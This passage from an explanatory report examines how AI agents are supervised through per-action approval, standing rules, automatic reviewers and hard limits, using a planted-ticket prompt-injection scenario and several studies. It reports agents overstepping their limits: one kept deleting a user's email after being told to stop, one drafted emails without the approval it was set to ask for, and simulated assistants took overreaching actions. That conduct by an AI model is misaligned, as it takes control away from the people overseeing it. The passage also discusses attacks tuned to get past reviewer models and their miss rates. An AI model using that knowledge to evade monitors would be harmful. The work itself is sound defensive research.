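Spillner and colleagues admit that they hid the test instruction too well, and some readers may have seen it and ignored it. The instruction was also odd rather than false about the task. The false green ticks in the study of Magentic-UI are closer to a false statement about the task, but the display changed so many things at once that nobody can isolate the effect of the ticks. One of Qin and Duan's wallet users said of the explanation, "If it ever got something wrong, that would be worse than no explanation."

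A worst case gives some idea of how often the consequence display can be wrong and still do better than the alternatives. This case assumes that everyone who reads a falsely reassuring statement approves the action, and that people who read correct statements still approve 24.2 percent of harmful actions. The display would then lose its advantage over the full log once about 11 percent of harmful proposals carried a false statement, and over the short description at about 41 percent. The monitor behind the display wrongly cleared about 6 percent of violations in its own test, which is below both limits, but an attacker would look for the kinds of action it misses.

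A proper test would leave out the changed recovery address in some prompts, and give the wrong number of accounts or the wrong source in others. It would include harmless calls that look alarming, such as a genuine firm-wide reset after a break-in, so that participants gained nothing by suspecting every call. It would also record who opened the evidence, and include a group shown no consequence statement, because a false statement could leave people worse off than seeing only "Update users".

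## When to ask a person, and what to leave to rules and automatic checks

If the identity system blocked any agent from changing more than 20 accounts a day, nobody would need to understand the prompt for ticket 4417. Such a limit is one of four ways to decide whether an agent's action may run, and many products combine several.

| Way to decide | Who decides, and when | What happens to the call for ticket 4417 |
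|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | The user, just before the action runs | The administrator sees the prompt and answers it |
| Standing rule | The user or their employer, before the work starts | The rule for account changes allows it, refuses it or passes it to the administrator |
| Automatic reviewer | A model, just before the action runs | The model compares the call with "clear the tickets", then lets it run, blocks it or asks |
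| Hard limit | Whoever runs the system, before the work starts | The system refuses it, even if the administrator approves |

Rules and limits restrain an agent only if a separate program enforces them. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop. Many coding tools let users write rules in a file that the agent reads, such as Claude Code's CLAUDE.md. Wang and colleagues consider this "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave", because an attacker may have misled the same model that interprets the file.

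### Three ways to supervise the same day

In August 2026 Yan compared approval of each action, automatic review and standing rules in an experiment with 113 people in the US who didn't work in software. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through one day of 18 actions. The day's task required 11, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven overreached, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass nobody had asked for.

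One group approved or refused all 18 actions. Another had an automatic reviewer that let eight actions run and asked about the other ten. The third group first wrote a standing rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. For each kind, they could let the assistant go ahead, make it ask first, or forbid it. Five harmless actions, such as adding the trip to the calendar, fitted none of the four kinds and ran automatically.

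| | Approval of each action | Automatic review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Approved when asked about overreach | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

In Yan's adjusted estimates, people who wrote their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action (95 percent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than people with the automatic reviewer (3.2 to 25.8), but this gap is no longer statistically reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons. People who wrote rules saw about seven fewer prompts each than people who approved each action, but didn't reliably save time.

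The rules blocked so few overreach actions because most of them left the decision to the user. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 245 overreach actions this group faced, the "never" rules blocked 31, the "allow" rules let 15 run, and the "ask" rules sent 199 back to the user, who approved 133. So of the 148 overreach actions that ran, users had approved 133 when asked.

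That can't be the whole explanation, because people who reviewed each action also had to answer a prompt about every overreach action, and they approved only 40 percent. Some of the difference arises because people in the group with rules never saw prompts about the kinds of action they had banned, so those most likely to refuse weren't counted in the approval rate. With automatic outcomes included, 60 percent of overreach actions still ran in that group, so this selection effect explains only about 6 of the 26 points between the two approval rates.

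Yan's data can't explain the rest. Someone who has chosen "ask me first" may take the prompt as a sign that the assistant is behaving as instructed, much as some participants in *Are You Sure?* felt safer because of a warning. Yan also added people to the rules group after random assignment ended. Among the 94 people who were randomly assigned, the gaps were larger, at 25.0 and 19.0 points, but only 16 of them had written rules.

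Choosing "ask" was often sensible, because a ban on spending would have stopped the ride to the airport as well as the lounge pass. But every action that read private information was overreach, so a ban on those would have blocked nothing legitimate. Participants didn't know in advance what the agent would try to do that day, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask" for reading private information, while only 10 chose "never".

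Some of the approvals may have reflected what people really wanted, since an unrequested action isn't always unwelcome. When asked, 88 percent of people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, while 21 percent let it announce their trip publicly. But Yan had asked everyone beforehand about similar actions, and participants in the group with rules approved 24 of the 56 prompts for overreach actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take. They may have reconsidered, or they may have given in because the assistant asked.

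The result for automatic review also depended on people. The reviewer flagged all seven overreach actions and three required ones, and the researchers had told participants that it would ask when it was unsure. Participants still approved 46 percent of the overreach. If the reviewer had refused everything it flagged, it would have blocked all the overreach, but it would also have blocked the airport ride and left a junk email in the inbox and a duplicate itinerary undeleted. The 54 percent figure therefore measures how people respond to the reviewer's flags, and the reviewer's accuracy on 18 scripted actions is weak evidence of how it would perform elsewhere.

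Experienced users can have the opposite problem and write rules that allow too much. According to Anthropic, about half of Claude Code's command-line users have written rules for shell commands, and nearly all of them have effectively allowed everything. Five percent of command-line users allow any shell command outright, and another 43 percent allow any program in a language such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell command can. Claude Code ignores rules this broad while its automatic reviewer is on.

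### Why these people refused more than Anthropic's testers

People asked to approve each action in Yan's study refused 60 percent of the overreach, while Anthropic's professional testers refused 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands. The testers' commands should have been easier to refuse, because they were plainly dangerous and a lounge pass is a minor expense. But money and private messages feel personal even in a simulation, and the testers had nothing of their own to lose.

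Wording probably helped Yan's participants. They read plain descriptions such as "Read your recent bank transactions", while the testers read commands, which a programmer can understand but has to stop and parse.

Harm was also much more frequent in Yan's study, at seven actions in 18, whereas each tester saw one dangerous command, sometimes after more than 50 harmless ones. A rough calculation suggests that frequency alone can't explain the gap. Yan's participants refused about 6 percent of required actions. Combined with the share of overreach they caught, this gives a d′ of about 1.8, close to the figure for the consequence display in the four-display experiment. If they had been as reluctant to refuse as ordinary Claude Code users, who refuse about 3 percent of prompts, they would still have caught about 47 percent of the overreach. This assumes they would have kept reading as carefully,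 but people tend to read less carefully when harm is rare.

The two groups also had different jobs. Yan told participants that their task was to make decisions "like supervising a new assistant", and the session took about 11 minutes. The testers were there to write code, and the prompts interrupted them. No experiment has varied wording, frequency and competing work separately, so we can't say how much each contributed. A firm that wants careful approvals can use plain words, ask rarely, and ask people who aren't in the middle of other work.

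### The case for an automatic reviewer

Claude Code's reviewer is meant to block calls that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. When it blocks one, the agent tries another approach or prompts the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user about each action.

Anthropic studied how the reviewer performs in real use by examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the reviewer. The rate was lower with the reviewer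 at every level of severity.

These percentages can't show that the reviewer caused the difference, because they are shares of flagged sessions, and flagging may work differently in the two modes. Suppose each mode had 63 sessions with serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 reviewed ones, the shares would be 6.3 and 2.4 percent, even though the amount of harm was the same. Comparing harm per thousand sessions, flagged or not, would avoid this problem.

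Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the risks their work involved. Manual sessions may include actions that no person saw, because a broad rule had already allowed them. Anthropic reports that agents work for longer stretches under the reviewer, which gives each session more chances to go wrong and probably biases the comparison against the reviewer. The figures fit the claim that the reviewer prevents harm, but the controlled experiment is better evidence.

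Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the reviewer by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which then gave the reviewer more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the improved reviewer caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the earlier version had caught. Across all the attacks, shared and unseen, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. Anthropic warns that this isn't the miss rate in ordinary use, because the attacks were designed to find the reviewer's weak points.

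In Trajectory Labs' prompt-injection tests, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the reviewer on. Those models resisted almost every attack even without it, so there were few attacks left for it to stop. A reviewer's effect was clearer with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where OpenAI's own automatic reviewer cut the attack success rate from 19 to 5.8 percent.

The results of these tests don't include how often the reviewer blocks harmless work. At Gusto, a company that uses the reviewer by default, about 10 percent of sessions included at least one block. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the reviewer is useful without slowing people down, but the figure doesn't show how many of those blocks were correct.

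### What a reviewer can't know

Wang and colleagues argue that people must remain part of these decisions, partly because a request leaves out things only the user knows. They cite a study in which letting agents ask clarifying questions improved their task success by up to 74 percent. Another reason is that an automatic reviewer is also a language model, so text that misleads the agent might mislead the reviewer too. Wang and colleagues expect both problems to persist as models improve.

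They also pointed out that in April 2026 none of the 21 products they examined relied on a model alone to judge whether an action matched the user's intent. That argument has weakened since August, when Anthropic made its reviewer the default for many users.

Attackers could still mislead the reviewer. Trajectory Labs tuned its attacks against an older Claude model, not the reviewer, so an attacker who studied the reviewer might do better. But that attacker would have to mislead two models with the same text. Without the reviewer, they would only have to mislead one model and get past a user who probably isn't reading. A designer can make the attack harder by showing the reviewer the user's request and the proposed call, but not the ticket.

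The administrator can't use their private knowledge to judge the firm-wide reset when the prompt doesn't show it. Even without that knowledge, a reviewer that had counted the accounts would find 2,316 changes suspicious for one ticket. If the call changed only one employee's recovery address, the reviewer and the administrator might not know whether that employee had asked for the change. The employee would know, so the best person to ask isn't always the one using the agent.

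Wang and colleagues want models to assist people's decisions, not replace them, for example by drafting rules for users to edit. They point to a system that predicts users' approval decisions with 85.1 percent accuracy. But matching users' decisions is a poor goal for a system meant to catch attacks. Anthropic's testers approved 86.4 percent of the dangerous commands, and a system that predicted their decisions perfectly would do the same.

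### What commercial agents let users choose

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried every available permission setting on five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer they could barely see or control. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that needed permission, and users could not approve any in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail without asking.

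Some permission settings didn't do what their labels suggested. The Claude chatbot offered "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, it sometimes created an email draft without asking, apparently because a model had treated the user's request as implied permission. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic. Users who chose "Needs approval" couldn't have known that some actions bypassed it, and the only stricter setting blocked the tool entirely.

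Permissions could also outlast the task they were for. Once a user let Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, read or delete files in a folder, they couldn't withdraw that permission within the app. New sessions started without it, but reopening the old session restored it. OpenAI's Codex was clearer. Its reviewer was off by default and easy to switch off again, but users couldn't turn it on for only some tools.

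Michael and Roesner also surveyed 21 research proposals and checked whether each one required little effort from the user, defined its rules formally, and enforced them without relying on a model's judgement. None did all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, while most of the commercial agents did. An administrator who later finds that a rule was too broad needs to be able to change it.

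### How often to interrupt

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) treats the timing of checks as a problem of saving time. Confirming every step takes a lot of the user's time, but if the agent pauses only at the end, an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. In a ten-step task where each step succeeds 90 percent of the time, only 35 percent of runs contain no mistake. If step 2 goes wrong and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to repeat nine steps. With a pause after step 5, it would repeat four.

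Zhou and colleagues first watched eight people use existing agents. When a result looked wrong, people usually went back to the beginning, looked for the first bad step, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest. The model adds up the expected time for this routine. If the user last confirmed step i and the agent next pauses after step j, the expected time to finish is:

T(i, j) = c + P · V(j) + Σ Eₘ · [Dₘ + F + Rₘ + V(m − 1)]

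Here c is the time the user needs to check the work at step j, and P is the chance that every step since i was right. V(j) is the expected time still needed after step j if all later pauses come at the best points. The sum runs over the steps m from i + 1 to j. Eₘ is the chance that the first mistake is at step m, Dₘ is the time to find it, F is the time to explain the correction, and Rₘ is the time to redo steps m to j. V(m − 1) is the expected time needed to continue from the last correct step. If every step succeeds with probability p, then P is p^(j−i) and Eₘ is p^(m−i−1)(1 − p).

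A program works backwards from the last step, finding the best place for the next pause from every possible starting point. More pauses are better when mistakes are more frequent or repairs take longer, and fewer are better when checking takes longer.

In a test with 48 people and a simulated agent, pauses chosen this way cut the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5 percent, compared with checking only at the end. Most participants (39 of 48) preferred the pauses. Nearly all the time saved was on tasks where the mistake came early, which took about 29 percent less time. Tasks took 2 percent less time when the mistake came midway and 4.5 percent more when it came late.

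The model suits long tasks whose mistakes are easy to recognise and repair. It assumes that a user who checks the work will see whether it is right, although people in the preliminary study missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. It also counts only time, so the worst outcome it allows for is having to redo the work. That doesn't hold for mistakes such as a stolen account. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

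For a single risky call, a simpler calculation is more useful. The expected benefit of asking is the chance that the call is harmful, times the chance that the user catches it, times the loss this prevents. Suppose that one call in a thousand is harmful. If a harmful file edit would take an hour to repair and the user catches 13.6 percent of harmful calls, each prompt saves about half a second on average, less than it takes to read one. If a harmful mass credential change would take up two hours for each of 2,316 employees and the administrator catches half of such calls, each prompt saves more than two hours of work on average. That would justify having the administrator phone a colleague before every such change. The prompts about file edits do more harm than good if they also lead the administrator to stop reading prompts.

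### Limits on credential changes

In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber agencies from five countries advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this means no helpdesk agent should be able to change credentials across a firm. The agencies describe a case much like ticket 4417. A support-ticket agent keeps relying on permissions checked once at start-up, so an attacker who has compromised one of its components can use sensitive account functions that should need a fresh check each time.

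For high-stakes actions, the agencies recommend both a person's approval and agreement among several agents. Agreement adds little if all the agents have read the same planted text. Cybersecurity Dive quotes the agencies' examples of actions "where the cost of error is high", which include system resets and deleting critical records. According to CyberScoop's account of the guidance, the system's designers, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

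The firm in the example could divide the agent's work as follows. The numbers are illustrative, and a real firm would base them on its own records.

| What the agent proposes | Who or what decides |
|---|---|
| Look up an account | A standing rule allows it |
| Reset the password on one ordinary account | An automatic reviewer checks that the account's owner asked for it |
| Change one recovery address | The account's owner confirms, and the change takes effect after 48 hours |
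| Change more than 20 accounts in a day | The identity system refuses |
| Change any administrator account | The identity system refuses |

The cap on numbers is the most effective protection against ticket 4417, because it works even if the administrator approves without reading. It has to limit the total number of accounts changed per day, not the number per call, or the agent could change them all one at a time. At 20 a day, changing all 2,316 accounts would take about four months. The agent could still change all 14 administrators' accounts, the most valuable ones, in a single day, so it shouldn't have permission to change those at all. Microsoft's Intune, which manages a company's computers and phones, lets a firm set which users and devices each role can act on. CISA (2026) urged companies to use such limits after an attack in March on the medical technology firm Stryker.

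A firm sometimes needs a mass reset, for example after a break-in. An administrator could start it in the identity system's own console, where the agent cannot influence what is displayed. A second administrator should also approve it. CISA recommends requiring approval from a second administrative account for high-impact actions such as wiping devices. At Bybit, extra signers added no protection because they all relied on the same false screen. The second administrator should therefore look up the number of accounts and the new addresses independently, and ideally know why the reset is happening.

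Staged execution limits the damage from a mistake nobody foresaw. The system could reset 20 ordinary accounts, wait, and continue only if nothing has broken. The wait has to be longer than problems take to appear, which was about an hour in Cloudflare's outage. Stages are less useful against an attacker, who can quietly take over the first 20 accounts while everything seems to work. To catch this, someone would have to inspect the new values.

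Confirmation through a separate channel replaces one very hard question with many easy ones. Before changing a recovery address, the identity system could send a message to the old address asking the account's owner, "Did you ask to change this?" The owner can answer without interpreting any technical details. The message has to come from the identity system and go somewhere the agent can't read, because an agent with access to the mailbox could confirm its own request. People who have lost access to their old address can't use this check, and they are often the ones who need the change. They could show identification to a colleague at the helpdesk instead.

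A delay gives people time to object. If new recovery addresses take effect only after 48 hours and the old ones work until then, an owner who sees the notice can cancel the change before the attacker can use it. Yan proposes a short countdown for reversible actions so that the user can stop them. Changing a recovery address needs a delay of days, because the owner may be asleep or on holiday. During a real break-in, the firm could reset passwords immediately and delay only the address changes.

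Anthropic's reviewer is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. The user can still leave the reviewed mode or run the command by hand, but the block helps because either workaround takes a deliberate step rather than a reflexive click. A limit inside the identity system is stronger, provided that neither the agent nor its user can raise it.

### Recovery after a harmful change

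Some harmful changes will still get through, so the firm has to prepare for recovery before it deploys the agent. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, part of the Australian government's policy for its own departments, calls for kill switches, rollback and a way to restore the last known safe state. For ticket 4417, the identity system would need to save the old recovery addresses where the agent can't overwrite them. The firm would also have to keep at least one administrator account that the agent can't access, so that somebody could still log in to make the repairs.

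Agents could also help plan the repairs. For *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,130 comparisons in which people read about an accident caused by an agent and chose between two recovery plans. People generally preferred fast, narrowly targeted repairs to thorough ones. In scenarios about granting access to systems, they gave more weight than usual to preventing a recurrence, communicating clearly and letting the people affected make choices. When two people judged the same pair of plans, they agreed only slightly more often than chance (a kappa of 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement).

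Li and colleagues trained a small model on these choices and used it to pick the best of ten plans written by an agent. They estimate that, on 50 simulated recovery tasks, people would prefer the resulting repairs to the same agent's unaided repairs about 67 percent of the time. The tasks began after someone had recognised the harm, and recognising it may be the hardest part of dealing with a quiet account takeover.

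People's preference for fast, targeted repairs could mislead a firm after a credential attack. Restoring the 2,316 recovery addresses would be quick and look complete, but it wouldn't remove an intruder who had already logged in. The administrator should first cut off the agent's access to the identity system, because the planted text could shape any recovery plan the agent writes. A new session that hasn't read the ticket could then list the affected accounts, and a person could decide which to disable first, starting with any the intruder has used.
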